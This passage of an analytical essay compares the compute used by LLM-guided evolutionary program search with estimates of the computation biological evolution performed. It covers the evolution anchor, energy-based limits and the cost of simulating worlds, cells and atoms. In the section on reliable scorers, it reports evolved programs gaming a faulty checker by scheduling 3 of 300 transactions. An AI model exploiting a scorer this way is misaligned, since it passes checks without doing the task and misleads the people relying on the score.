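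The first two rows are the relevant ones for someone deciding whether to run another search, because the model already exists and many other people use it. By that measure, the search takes very little compute. The full training compute matters more for judging how hard it is to produce such abilities from nothing. With training included, one improved circle packing took 10^25 FLOP, 12 million times as much as the search alone. Attributing all of the training to a single search overstates the compute it needed if the same model also writes software and answers questions. But a method that works only after such training can't be evidence that search from scratch takes only a few hundred trials.

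The last row is too broad to be useful. Every human invention depends on human evolution, so including it would give a paper clip and a language model about the same total. The row does show that evolutionary search with a language model isn't an independent alternative to natural selection, since much of what guides the search came from people, and therefore indirectly from evolution.

#### From many trials to a better-trained model

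The FunSearch team estimated the energy for a similar comparison. Generating 2 million programs with StarCoder, an open model with 15 billion weights, would take 250 to 500 kilowatt-hours, or about 0.5% of the energy used to train it. Counting all the training would multiply the total by about 200, compared with 12 million in the circle-packing example. StarCoder never found the full 3,003-list set, so the estimate is for a search that fell short.

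FunSearch used millions of trials, while its successors used thousands or hundreds, with larger models that took more computation to train. The problems differ, so the counts aren't strictly comparable, but part of the apparent gain in efficiency came from moving computation from the search into training. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve does better with stronger models, whereas FunSearch gained nothing from larger ones.

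Scoring proposals can also take more computation than generating them. Lange and colleagues used ShinkaEvolve to design part of the error measure for training another language model. Each of 30 trials trained a small model, with 82 million weights in use at a time, on 2 billion tokens. That took about 10^18 FLOP, more than all 150 proposals took in the circle-packing example. The fitness test therefore took most of the computation, as Shulman and Bostrom expect for evolving intelligence.

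#### Knowledge that people add

Researchers also put knowledge into the setup of a search, and a FLOP count leaves this out. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing included the best known result, a suggestion to place circles at the corners, and the name of a suitable optimisation routine, SLSQP, which the winning program used. Gideoni and colleagues ran the search three times with this prompt and three times with one that contained very little expert advice. The search reached the published result in all three runs with the standard prompt, but in one of the three with the other prompt.

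The way people formulate a problem can matter even more. In one problem from analysis, where lower values are better, AlphaEvolve improved the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and every method Gideoni and colleagues tried reached the same value. When they rewrote the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions, every method reached 0.3482, a further improvement about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

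*Mathematical discoveries* reports a similar benefit from keeping the program fixed around the function being evolved. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. This work resembles the choice of five positions in Yang and colleagues' enzyme.

### The need for a reliable scorer

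All of these searches need a program that scores candidates automatically. Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that need manual experiments, and Lange and colleagues limit ShinkaEvolve to problems with well-defined numerical goals. Mathematics suits the method because checking that circles don't overlap is much easier than packing them well.

A search can also exploit mistakes in the scorer. In one of Oved and colleagues' tasks, programs had to schedule 300 database transactions so that they finished quickly. One program scored five times the baseline by scheduling only 3 of them. The scorer checked that the listed transactions formed a valid order, but not that all 300 were listed. In the worst run, the 69 best distinct programs all used this trick, because selection had spread it as it would a real improvement.

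Random variation in the scores causes a similar problem. Gideoni and colleagues evolved ways of organising several calls to a language model, using questions from a 2024 mathematics competition. On the 2025 questions, accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for every automatically designed method. Asking the model repeatedly and taking the most common answer lost only about 5 points and scored higher than all of them. The search had probably selected designs that scored well by luck. Retesting promising designs reduces this problem but takes more computation.

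Natural selection has no separate scorer that could contain such a mistake. A tapeworm has no gut and absorbs food its host has digested. An engineer who wanted a better digestive system would call this cheating, but natural selection depends only on reproduction, and the tapeworm reproduces. Natural selection can therefore improve any heritable ability that affects reproduction, including those nobody knows how to measure.

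For the same reason, natural selection can't be aimed at a chosen ability. When survival was the only test in simulated worlds, two-byte programs sometimes took over. An engineer who wanted to evolve general intelligence would need either a score that remains a good measure of it throughout a long search, or a world in which intelligence helps organisms reproduce.

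## Estimates of how much computation evolution performed

The simplest measure of the size of evolution's search is the number of organisms that have lived. Most estimates count events inside those organisms, such as neurons firing or chemical bonds breaking. The results vary from about 10^40 to 10^60 operations, mainly because the estimators count different things.

### Counting the trials

Shulman and Bostrom cite 4 to 6 × 10^30 prokaryotes (bacteria and other cells without a nucleus) alive today, 10^19 insects and fewer than 10^10 people. The prokaryote count dates from 1998 and the insect count from 1952, and newer work suggests lower numbers for both. Kurian (2025), in *Computational capacity of life in relation to the universe*, uses a census of living matter that puts bacteria at 70 billion tonnes of carbon. If a typical cell contains 5 × 10^-14 grams of carbon, there are about 1.4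 × 10^30 bacteria. In 2023 Yuval Rosenberg and colleagues estimated that soil contains 10^19 arthropods, but about 95% of them are mites and springtails, which zoologists don't class as insects.

The number of organisms that have ever lived is harder to estimate. The computer scientist Eric Baum suggested between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures. The low end is too low if bacteria count, since more than 10^30 are alive now. In 2023 Peter Crockford and colleagues estimated from the history of photosynthesis that 10^39 to 10^40 cells have existed, which is at the top of Baum's range.

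Baum used his figure to argue that evolution could not have worked by brute force. With 10^40 trials, a search could test every possible DNA sequence only up to about 66 letters long, and the human genome has 3 × 10^9 letters.

Very few of these trials involved a nervous system. *Estimates for the Prebiotic Reaction Volume Necessary for the Origin of Life* (2026) calculates cell numbers from the carbon in each group of organisms and the size of its cells, and describes a continuous fall in numbers as cells became more complex. Animals are rarer still. If 10^21 small worms were alive at any time and went through ten generations a year, 6 × 10^30 of them have lived in the past 600 million years, which is less than one for every hundred million cells that have existed. But testing a worm takes far more computation than testing a bacterium if one counts only nervous systems, as in the best-known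 estimate.

### The evolution anchor

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (TAI stands for transformative AI), got her total for all nervous systems by multiplying three rough figures:

10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s each × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

Time is the most certain of the three inputs. Nearly all animals have neurons, so the first nervous systems probably appeared around when animals split from other complex life. Cotra puts this at about 6 × 10^8 years ago, or 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounds down to 10^16.

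She bases the number of animals on nematodes, a group of mostly tiny worms that includes *C. elegans*. She cites a range of 10^20 to 10^22 alive today and uses the middle of that range. A 2019 survey by Johan van den Hoogen and colleagues found about 4.4 × 10^20 in surface soils alone, so her figure looks reasonable for the present.

The rate of 10,000 FLOP/s per worm is close to one operation per second for each of the roughly 7,500 synapses in *C. elegans*. Together, the worms would perform 10^25 FLOP/s. Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP/s each would perform almost as much, about 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s. But people were far rarer for most of history, while Cotra thinks the number of tiny animals probably stayed similar. She therefore assumed that the average ancestor had about as much computing power as a nematode.

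Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, find such numbers hard to believe. They cite an estimate that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which the worms would perform in about two seconds. This is a reason to doubt that FLOP measure the same thing in both cases, but it doesn't show which input is wrong.

#### The weakest inputs

The rate per animal is the least certain of the three numbers. *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so 10,000 FLOP/s is about 33 FLOP/s per neuron. A simple computer model of a neuron needs about 1,000 FLOP/s, according to Shulman and Bostrom, and an electrically realistic one needs 1.2 million. Simulating the same worms over the same period with the realistic model would take about 4 × 10^45 FLOP. The human brain is equally hard to convert to FLOP/s, and Ahuja and Schmidt note that estimates range from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21.

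The worm population of 500 million years ago is more uncertain than today's, and Cotra assumes that the number has stayed the same. If the true average were ten or a hundred times lower, the total would fall by the same factor, but the choice of neuron model can change it by more.

The estimate also depends on which animals' brains it counts. Most animals that ever lived, including today's nematodes, have no human descendants. If we count only the human line since its split from chimpanzees, with 10,000 individuals alive at a time and 10^15 FLOP/s each, then over six million years (1.9 × 10^14 seconds) the total is about 2 × 10^33 FLOP, or 50 million times less than 10^41. The real population was probably larger than 10,000 and the early brains were smaller, but neither correction closes much of the gap. This narrow count omits the evolution before the split and the predators, prey and competitors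 that exerted much of the selection pressure, while the 10^41 estimate includes vast numbers of animals that had no effect on human evolution.

Cotra says that she has spent the least time on this anchor and expects that more research could easily improve the inputs. She notes that 10^41 may be too low because it leaves out the precursors of neurons, and because simulating the DNA of the simplest animals might take more computation than simulating their nervous systems. She assumes that these omissions roughly offset the savings an engineer could make. Her full estimate is a wide distribution around 10^41, with a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude for this adjustment alone. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, adds that the count covers neurons but not the environment they evolved in.

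Kurian gets a similar rate by a different method. He starts with an estimate that all animals together contain 2 billion tonnes of carbon. He assumes that brains hold 1% of that carbon and that each neuron contains a billionth of a gram of it, which gives 2 × 10^22 neurons. At 1,000 operations per second each, they perform 2 × 10^25 operations per second, twice Cotra's rate.

The two estimates agree partly by luck. Cotra puts the total number of neurons in worms at 3 × 10^23, 15 times Kurian's figure for all animals, but her rate per neuron is 30 times lower than his. Errors in opposite directions could produce the same match, so his calculation supports hers only weakly.

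### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom asked how fast a computer would have to be to re-run the evolution of nervous systems in a year. They started with 10^19 insects and assumed each had 10^5 neurons, like a fruit fly, for a total of 10^24 neurons. They then multiplied by ten to cover other animals, including birds, mammals and copepods, which are small aquatic crustaceans.

These figures are deliberately high. A honeybee has almost a million neurons and an ant about 250,000, but most smaller insects may have only a few thousand. By comparison, the human population before agriculture was under ten million, so it had fewer than 10^18 neurons in total.

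Running a billion years in one year means running a billion times faster than life. The required speed is therefore

10^25 neurons × 10^9 × FLOP/s per neuron = 10^34 × FLOP/s per neuron

The last factor depends on how much detail the simulation includes. Simple models take about 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which describes the electrical currents across a neuron's membrane, takes 1.2 million. Dividing each neuron into many compartments adds another three or four orders of magnitude, while treating groups of neurons as single units requires two or three orders of magnitude less than the simple models.

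Multiplying the speed by the 3.15 × 10^7 seconds in a year gives the total computation, which can be compared with the evolution anchor.

| Kind of model | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed needed to finish in a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 1 | 10^34 FLOP/s | 3 × 10^41 FLOP |
| Simple neurons | 1,000 | 10^37 FLOP/s | 3 × 10^44 FLOP |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 1.2 × 10^6 | 10^40 FLOP/s | 4 × 10^47 FLOP |
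| Many compartments | 1.2 × 10^10 | 10^44 FLOP/s | 4 × 10^51 FLOP |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range of speeds as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The upper figure agrees with this arithmetic, but the lower is a thousand times too low. At 10^31 FLOP/s, each neuron would get a thousandth of a FLOP per second, less than any of their models needs. They would get this figure if they divided 10^34 by 1,000 for the most abstract model without first multiplying by 1,000 for the simple one. Bostrom repeated the range in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

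The correction supports their conclusion. They compare the range with a supercomputer that ran at 10^16 FLOP/s and say that even a century of progress at one order of magnitude every 6.7 years would not close the gap. A century at that rate adds 15 orders of magnitude, which would just reach 10^31 FLOP/s but fall a thousand times short of 10^34.

With the correction, the lowest version of this estimate is three times Cotra's 10^41. The version with simple neurons is about 3,000 times Cotra's figure, because it includes about 30 times as many neurons, assumes 30 times as much computation for each and covers a longer period. The higher rows aren't useful measures of how much computation evolution performed, because the neurons and the work they did are the same in every row and only the detail of the simulation changes.

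### Estimates from energy

Physics provides a limit that doesn't require counting neurons. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at temperature T takes at least k·T·ln 2 joules, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. The total energy available to life therefore limits how many bits it could have erased.

The forecaster Ege Erdil used this to check the evolution anchor in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*. Ahuja and Schmidt set out the steps. The Earth has an energy budget of about 4 × 10^24 joules a year from sunlight, and radiates it back into space. At 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of space, erasing a bit takes at least 3 × 10^-23 joules, so the budget would cover about 10^47 erasures a year. Erdil then made four reductions:

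- two to three orders of magnitude, because one FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures
- four to five, because real systems operate far above the limit
- two to three, because most of the energy played no part in evolution
- two, because the Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin

Together these remove 10 to 13 orders of magnitude, which leaves between 10^34 and 10^37 FLOP a year. Erdil used 10^36, and a billion years at that rate gives 10^45 FLOP. He offers this total as large enough to be safe, so it doesn't conflict with Cotra's lower estimate.

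The reductions agree well with other figures, though they look like guesses. A human brain uses about 20 watts. If it performs 10^15 FLOP/s, each FLOP takes 2 × 10^-14 joules, about seven million times the Landauer limit at 300 kelvin. That falls within the six to eight orders of magnitude that Erdil allowed for the first two reductions combined.

For the third reduction, Lloyd and Reilly (2025) estimate in *Natural Intelligence* that photosynthesis captures 10^14 to 10^15 watts, two to three orders of magnitude below the total energy budget. So Erdil's 10^45 is roughly the computation life would have performed if all the energy that plants and microbes captured for a billion years had powered tissue as efficient as a human brain.

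Nervous systems can have used only a small part of the energy photosynthesis captures, because most of it powered plants, microbes and the rest of the animal body. Cotra's 10^25 FLOP/s would need 2 × 10^11 watts at the brain's efficiency. That is 0.02% to 0.2% of the total, so her rate is plausible on energy grounds. This check can't confirm the conversion to FLOP, because both assume the same speed for the human brain.

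Landauer's principle is also easy to misapply. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert describes widespread confusion between logical reversibility, which means an operation's input can be recovered from its output, and thermodynamic reversibility, which means the operation can be undone without a net increase in entropy. A system can erase bits in a thermodynamically reversible way, and it can waste energy on operations that erase nothing. The heat an animal gives off can therefore be used to calculate the maximum number of bits it erased, but not the number of operations it performed. Living systems differ greatly in how close they come to that maximum. Scientific American's *To Find Life in the Universe, Find the Computation* reports that adding an amino acid to a growing protein takes less than ten times the minimum energy. By the calculation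 above, the brain uses millions of times the minimum for each FLOP.

#### Human efficiency as the exchange rate

Ahuja and Schmidt based their estimate on human energy efficiency instead of the Landauer limit. They assumed that people perform more FLOP per joule than sunlight yields on average, because most sunlight powers no information processing. Applying human efficiency to all the energy the Earth absorbed in a billion years should therefore give an upper bound. They report 2 × 10^40 FLOP if efficiency is calculated from the energy in a person's food, and 6 × 10^40 if it is calculated from the energy the brain alone uses.

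Both figures are lower than Cotra's 10^41, but they do not follow from the method as described. A billion years of the Earth's energy budget is 4 × 10^33 joules. A person uses about 100 watts from food, so at 10^15 FLOP/s each FLOP takes 10^-13 joules, and the total is 4 × 10^46 FLOP. Using the brain's 20 watts instead gives 2 × 10^47. Even if the brain performs only 10^12 FLOP/s, the bottom of the quoted range, the food calculation gives 4 × 10^43.

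Ahuja and Schmidt give best guesses of 1.8 × 10^37 and 8.7 × 10^37 FLOP, in addition to their upper bounds. These guesses are about half of what a single year of sunlight would give at 10^15 FLOP/s, so the factor missing from their spreadsheet may be the billion years. They published the work as an unpolished draft and say the whole conversion may be flawed. Their figures are not a good reason to lower the evolution anchor.

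### Counting molecular events

Cells process information without neurons when they copy DNA, detect chemicals and switch genes on and off. Some physicists have tried to count all of this activity.

Lloyd and Reilly define a "bio-op" as an elementary molecular change with a biological function, such as making or breaking a chemical bond, absorbing a photon in photosynthesis or binding a neurotransmitter. Covalent bonds have energies of 1 to 3 electron volts (one electron volt is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules). The weaker bonds that hold folded proteins and paired DNA strands together have at most a tenth of that energy. Dividing the 10^14 to 10^15 watts that photosynthesis captures by these energies gives 10^33 to 10^35 bio-ops per second, or 10^50 to 10^52 over the four billion years of life.

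Other estimates of this kind vary widely. According to *Life's Energy and Information*, Gorshkov estimated 10^35 bits per second for all living things, also from photosynthesis, by assuming that they compute at close to the greatest possible efficiency. In *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere*, Landenmark and colleagues (2015) calculated that if cells were transcribing all the world's DNA at 30 letters per second, the total rate would be 10^39 letters per second. That is at least 10,000 times as many events as Lloyd and Reilly think captured sunlight can power, so most DNA must be idle at any moment. Landenmark and colleagues present their figure only as a potential rate and say that nobody knows how much DNA is active.

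Kurian gives a much higher figure, concluding that life can have performed no more than about 10^60 operations. In many cells, protein fibres contain networks of tryptophan, a light-absorbing molecule. His group's experiments found that these networks can share a single photon and release it faster than one molecule could, an effect called superradiance. He treats each fibre as able to perform 10^13 operations per second and assumes 100 fibres in every cell that has a nucleus. His stated inputs multiply to about 7 × 10^58, but he works only to rough orders of magnitude.

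Lloyd and Reilly tried to verify his results and got very different numbers. They describe his lower bound, about 10^40, as a count of superradiant photons, and his upper bound as what would be possible if life devoted its entire mass-energy to computation. In his own paper, 10^40 is the older figure, based on ordinary neurons, and 10^60 is based on superradiance. Their description is therefore inaccurate, but their use of energy exposes a serious problem with his total. At his rate of 10^41 operations per second, erasing even one bit per operation at 300 kelvin would take at least 3 × 10^20 watts, more than a thousand times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Operations that erase nothing could escape this limit. But the experiments measured how the fibres emit light, and they don't show that cells use the effect to compute.

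#### Why breaking a bond is not a FLOP

A FLOP takes two numbers, often of 32 bits each, and produces a sum or product that the next operation can use, whereas a broken bond is a single change in one molecule. When an animal digests starch, it breaks enormous numbers of nearly identical bonds, and the result is the same sugar whichever bond breaks first. Counting each broken bond as an operation therefore includes a great deal of chemistry that doesn't affect any decision.

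Estimates of the brain's computation differ by a factor of millions for the same brain activity, depending on what counts as computation. Lloyd and Reilly get about 10^19 operations per second if they count every neurotransmitter molecule that binds to a receptor. They get between 10^15 and 10^18 if they count the firing of neurons or synapses, and a few times 10^12 if they count only the information in the pattern of spikes.

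Counting small physical events would inflate the performance of computers too. A comment under Erdil's post gives 76 billion transistors and 2.2 billion cycles per second for the RTX 4090 graphics card. That allows up to 1.7 × 10^20 switching events per second, about two million times the card's roughly 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Lloyd and Reilly estimate that a human body performs 10^20 to 10^22 bio-ops per second and compare this with the logical operations of all the world's computers. If each transistor switch counted as an operation, one graphics card would be near the bottom of the body's range.

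A bond doesn't correspond to a fixed number of FLOP either. One bond may contribute far less than a FLOP to an animal's behaviour, yet simulating how it breaks can take millions of FLOP, because the program has to calculate the forces between atoms. The figure of 10^50 to 10^52 therefore can't replace 10^41 in a forecast of computing needs without first being multiplied by an unknown conversion factor, which could be far above or far below one.

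### The estimates side by side

The table gives each estimate's total for the whole period it covers. The second row uses the corrected low end, and the fourth and fifth rows give the published figures.

| Estimate | What it counts | Period | Result | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Activity of all nervous systems | 6 × 10^8 years | 10^41 FLOP | The FLOP/s of a worm |
| Shulman and Bostrom | Simulation of 10^25 neurons | 10^9 years | 3 × 10^41 to 4 × 10^51 FLOP | How much detail a neuron needs |
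| Erdil | The Earth's energy budget at the Landauer limit, after reductions | 10^9 years | 10^45 FLOP | Includes energy that nervous systems never used |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, food energy | The same budget at a human body's efficiency | 10^9 years | 2 × 10^40 FLOP | Stated inputs give about 4 × 10^46 |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, brain energy | The same budget at a human brain's efficiency | 10^9 years | 6 × 10^40 FLOP | Stated inputs give about 2 × 10^47 |
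| Lloyd and Reilly | Chemical bonds and similar events | 4 × 10^9 years | 10^50 to 10^52 bio-ops | No conversion to FLOP |
| Kurian, neurons | Neurons firing in all animals | History of life | 10^40 operations | His own rate gives 10^41 or more |
| Kurian, protein fibres | Superradiant states in cells with nuclei | Age of the Earth | 10^60 operations | Would need more energy than sunlight supplies if operations erase bits |

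A reasonable central estimate for the activity of nervous systems is 10^41 FLOP, but only if each synapse is counted as performing about one FLOP per second. Including the electrical behaviour of each neuron would add several orders of magnitude. If the human brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s and other nervous systems are no more energy-efficient, photosynthesis captures too little energy for the total to exceed about 10^45 FLOP. Larger totals come from assuming a more detailed simulation or counting a different kind of event.

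### Computation per bit

Dividing the total FLOP by the bits of information the search produced makes it easier to compare evolution with other searches. Selection may have filled only part of the human genome's capacity, so the result depends on whether one counts the full capacity or only the part selection filled.

| Computation counted | Bits counted | FLOP per bit |
|---|---|---|
| All nervous systems, 10^41 FLOP | Full capacity of the genome, 6 × 10^9 | 2 × 10^31 |
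| All nervous systems, 10^41 FLOP | One bit a year for 6 × 10^8 years | 2 × 10^32 |
| All nervous systems, 10^41 FLOP | Worden's maximum for the design of a brain, 10^7 | 10^34 |
| Human line since the split from chimpanzees, 2 × 10^33 FLOP | One bit per generation, 240,000 | 8 × 10^27 |
| Human line since the split from chimpanzees, 2 × 10^33 FLOP | Ceiling of 600 bits per generation, 1.4 × 10^8 | 10^25 |

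The first three rows divide the computation of all animals by the bits of one species, although the same 10^41 FLOP also went into evolving the genes of beetles and squid. If ten million species each had 10^8 bits that no other species shared, the total would be 10^15 bits and the ratio would fall to 10^26 FLOP per bit. The number of distinct bits is unknown, because related species share most of their genes and most species are extinct.

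The last two rows count the computation and the information for the same line of descent, so they are more meaningful. They still differ by a factor of 600, which comes entirely from the disagreement over how fast selection can accumulate information.

Training a neural network takes far less computation per bit. Pretraining the Qwen2.5 model with 7.6 billion weights took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. In 2024 Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated that a language model can store about two bits of factual knowledge per weight. That would be 1.5 × 10^10 bits for this model, or 5 × 10^13 FLOP per bit, at least a hundred billion times less than for the human line. But the two kinds of bit are very different, because the training text already contains the facts that the model records, whereas useful genetic changes had to be found through differences in survival. One bit in a genome can also alter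 how billions of synapses form.

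## The cost of simulating bodies, environments and whole worlds

Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP covers only nervous systems. Sempere objects that re-running evolution on a computer would also require simulating the world the animals lived in. A neuron in an animal's eye fires in response to something outside the animal, so a program can't compute what the neuron does without also computing the animal's surroundings. He gives the example of the Go program AlphaGo, which needed a simulated board as well as a network.

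The objection matters only if simulating the environment takes a lot of computation compared with simulating the neurons. Misha Yagudin, who discussed the post with Sempere, suggested that an extra 10% would fall within the estimate's margin of error. He thought it would be a concern if the environment took as much computation as the neurons. Leaving it out would be a mistake if it took ten times as much, and a disaster if it took 10^10 times as much.

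Cotra's report considered how much computation the environment would need. She thought game-playing programs use roughly as much computation as the games they play, and expected the model to account for most of the total in future training as well. She therefore added nothing for the environment, though she was less sure about worlds with complex physics or other creatures. Jennifer Lin, whose review Ahuja and Schmidt summarise, thinks a re-run of evolution would need an Earth-like environment and simulated bodies, with senses and limbs, to connect the brains to it. She expects engineers to be able to build such a world, but says running it could take a significant share of the computation.

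### What the neurons' budget would buy

A commenter on Sempere's post asked how detailed a simulated world could be without changing Cotra's total. The neurons in her estimate perform 10^25 FLOP/s, and the estimate is so uncertain that another 4 × 10^24 FLOP/s would make no real difference. The Earth's surface covers 5 × 10^14 square metres, so this extra computation would provide about 8 × 10^9 FLOP/s per square metre. A square 10 metres across would get 8 × 10^11 FLOP/s for its physics and appearance, which is roughly the power of a graphics card. The commenter thought this was probably enough, especially if the program used a smaller planet and did little computation for empty regions.

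Sempere doubted parts of this plan. Animals and objects would keep crossing from one square to the next, so neighbouring computers would have to exchange data constantly. A program that skips empty regions would also have to keep them consistent with the rest of the world for when an animal arrives. These problems would make the simulation harder to write and slower to run, but it isn't clear that they would add many orders of magnitude to the computation needed.

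The plan is harder to apply to small animals, as the commenter acknowledged. If 10^21 worms share the budget equally, each gets 4,000 FLOP/s for its body and surroundings, less than half of what Cotra allows for its 302 neurons.

### Worlds that all the animals share

The computation needed for each simulated second can be written as

W + N · (n + b)

where W is the computation for the shared world, N is the number of animals alive, n is the computation for one nervous system, and b is the computation for one body and whatever the program simulates separately for that animal. Cotra's estimate is N · n. The totals below all use her 10^16 seconds.

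Sempere's least compute-intensive example of W is the video game Minecraft. Its recommended hardware can perform about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, almost all of it in the graphics card. Running one copy for 10^16 seconds would take 5 × 10^27 FLOP, 20 trillion times less than simulating the neurons. But one copy simulates only the land near the player. If each copy handles a patch 400 metres across, covering the Earth takes about 3 billion copies. Together they would perform 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or 1.6 × 10^37 FLOP in total, which is still about 6,000 times less than simulating the neurons.

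For a more realistic world, Ahuja and Schmidt used a global atmosphere model that ran on Japan's Earth Simulator, a supercomputer with a top speed of 4.1 × 10^13 FLOP/s. They multiplied that speed by 10^16 seconds to get 4 × 10^29 FLOP. This is too high, because it assumes that the computer takes a second to simulate a second of weather. By their own figures, it simulated a day in 1,518 seconds, using 4 × 10^16 FLOP. That is about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per simulated second, so the total is 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the same as for a single copy of Minecraft.

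That model divided the atmosphere into columns roughly 10 km across, far too coarse to include a gust of wind that an animal could feel. Halving the width of the columns takes about eight times as much computation, because there are four times as many columns and the time steps must be half as long. The model would need 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s with columns 10 metres across, and 5 × 10^23 FLOP/s, or 5% of the neurons' total, with columns 1 metre across. Making the layers of air equally thin would multiply this by at least a hundred, and the air would then take more computation than all the nervous systems. A shared world therefore has little effect on Cotra's estimate unless its physics is detailed down to about a metre.

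### A body for every animal

N · b grows much faster than W because each extra FLOP/s per animal adds 10^21 FLOP/s to the total. The developers of MuJoCo, a physics engine that many robotics researchers use, report about a million time steps per second for a simple humanoid on one A100 graphics chip. At 200 steps per simulated second, the chip can run 5,000 humanoids in real time. The chip can perform 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s, so each body takes up about 4 × 10^9 FLOP/s of its capacity.

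Giving each of 10^21 animals a body like this would take 4 × 10^30 FLOP/s, or 4 × 10^46 FLOP in total, which is 400,000 times Cotra's figure. A worm has no limbs, so a simpler model might do, but its soft body pushes through wet soil, which is harder to simulate than stiff limbs on a flat floor. At 10^11 FLOP/s per worm, a more generous allowance also considered in the reply under Sempere's post, the total would be 10^48 FLOP.

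Whether the body or the brain takes more computation depends on the size of the brain. This body takes 400,000 times as much computation as a worm's brain, at 10^4 FLOP/s, and 250,000 times less than a human brain, at 10^15 FLOP/s. The body and brain take equal computation at about 4 million simple model neurons, a number between those of a honeybee and a mouse. Ten billion human-sized brains would take the same 10^25 FLOP/s as Cotra's worms, and simulating their bodies would add almost nothing to that total.

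So Cotra's expectation that brains would take more computation to simulate than their environment is reasonable for large animals, but not for the tiny ones that make up her total. Putting the worms in a shared world doesn't avoid the problem, because a world divided into 10-metre squares would contain nothing for them to sense. There would be 2 million worms per square metre, each following chemical traces over millimetres and squeezing between grains of soil. Representing soil at that scale would make W enormous too.

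### Whole cells

A body model treats muscles and skin as simple moving parts. Biologists can now simulate some of the chemistry inside a cell, but only in the simplest cells. Yates (2026), in *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*, describes a simulation of JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium stripped down to fewer than 500 genes. Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, modelled its metabolism, gene activity, growth and division in three dimensions. The simulated cell cycle matched the real one to within two minutes on average.

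One cell cycle lasts 105 minutes in a living cell and took six days to simulate on two graphics chips, about 80 times as long. According to QCB, the University of Illinois centre whose members did the work, simulating 50 cells took 15,000 chip-hours. If the chips were A100s running at full capacity, each cell took 2 × 10^19 FLOP, or about 3 × 10^15 FLOP per simulated second. Simulating one very small bacterium in real time would then take about three times the computing speed Cotra assumes for a human brain.

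The worm *C. elegans* has about 1,000 cells in its body, so 10^21 worms have about 10^24. If each cell took as many FLOP per second to simulate as the bacterium, simulating all of them for 10^16 seconds would take 3 × 10^55 FLOP. This is probably far too low, because animal cells are much larger and more complicated. Including the roughly 10^30 bacteria alive at any time would raise the total to 3 × 10^61 FLOP.

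Coarser models need less computation. *Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype* describes an earlier simulation of a similar bacterium, *Mycoplasma genitalium*, which split the cell's activity into 28 modules and updated them once per simulated second. Simulating one division took 10 hours on 128 processor cores, about as long as the real cell takes to divide. At 10^10 FLOP/s per core, that is about 5 × 10^16 FLOP, less than 1/400 of what the newer model needed.

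Neither model could support open-ended evolution as it stands, because both rely on laboratory measurements of how a real cell behaves. If a mutation gave an enzyme a shape that has never existed, there would be no measurement of how fast it works. The program would have to predict its speed from its structure, for example by simulating its atoms.

### Every atom

*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* contains the best-known estimate at this level. The post argues that neurons have no special status in evolution, because selection changes DNA and a brain matters only through its effect on reproduction. The calculation therefore covers all the atoms in living things and their surroundings:

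10^28 atoms per person × 10^10 people × 10^6 for everything else = 10^44 atoms

Simulating 10^44 atoms for 10^16 seconds, at one FLOP per atom per second, takes 10^60 FLOP. The post gives 10^40 atoms and 10^70 FLOP, but neither number follows from its inputs. Ahuja and Schmidt noticed the error in the FLOP figure and use 10^60.

By the post's own account, one FLOP per atom per second is too low. The whole-cell simulations show this too, since simulating every bacterium, even with a model that averages over atoms, would already take more than 10^60 FLOP.

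Molecular dynamics, the standard way to simulate atoms, calculates the forces on each atom, moves it a tiny distance and repeats. Bonds vibrate so fast that a typical step covers only about two femtoseconds, or 2 × 10^-15 seconds, so one simulated second takes 5 × 10^14 steps. At one FLOP per atom per step, the total rises to 5 × 10^74 FLOP.

A step takes far more than one FLOP, though. In water, an atom has about 400 others within a nanometre, a common cut-off for calculating forces directly. Counting each pair once leaves about 200 pairs per atom, and at roughly 50 FLOP per pair, each atom needs about 10,000 FLOP per step. The corrected total is

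10^60 × 5 × 10^14 × 10^4 = 5 × 10^78 FLOP

which is almost 19 orders of magnitude above the published figure. Even this covers only part of the planet, because the oceans alone contain about 10^47 atoms. Ordinary molecular dynamics also can't make or break chemical bonds, so it couldn't simulate digestion or the copying of DNA. Quantum-mechanical methods can, but they take much more computation per atom, and the amount per atom usually rises as the system gets larger.

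Simulations at this level are still far from covering one cell's life. Stevens, Grünewald and colleagues (2023), in *Molecular dynamics simulation of an entire cell*, built a model of the same minimal bacterium in its surrounding water, with more than six billion atoms in total. They grouped the atoms into 561 million beads, which makes simulations about a thousand times faster. They had the starting positions of all the beads but couldn't yet run the model, because the main software for such simulations had trouble handling so many particles.

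Simulating one second of that bacterium's life, with every atom modeled separately, would take about 3 × 10^28 FLOP. The largest published estimate of the compute used to train an AI model is Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would be enough to simulate about 17 milliseconds of the bacterium's life.

### The levels compared

| What the computer simulates | FLOP per simulated second | Total for 10^16 seconds | Compared with the neurons |
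|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of Minecraft | 5 × 10^11 | 5 × 10^27 | 2 × 10^13 times less |
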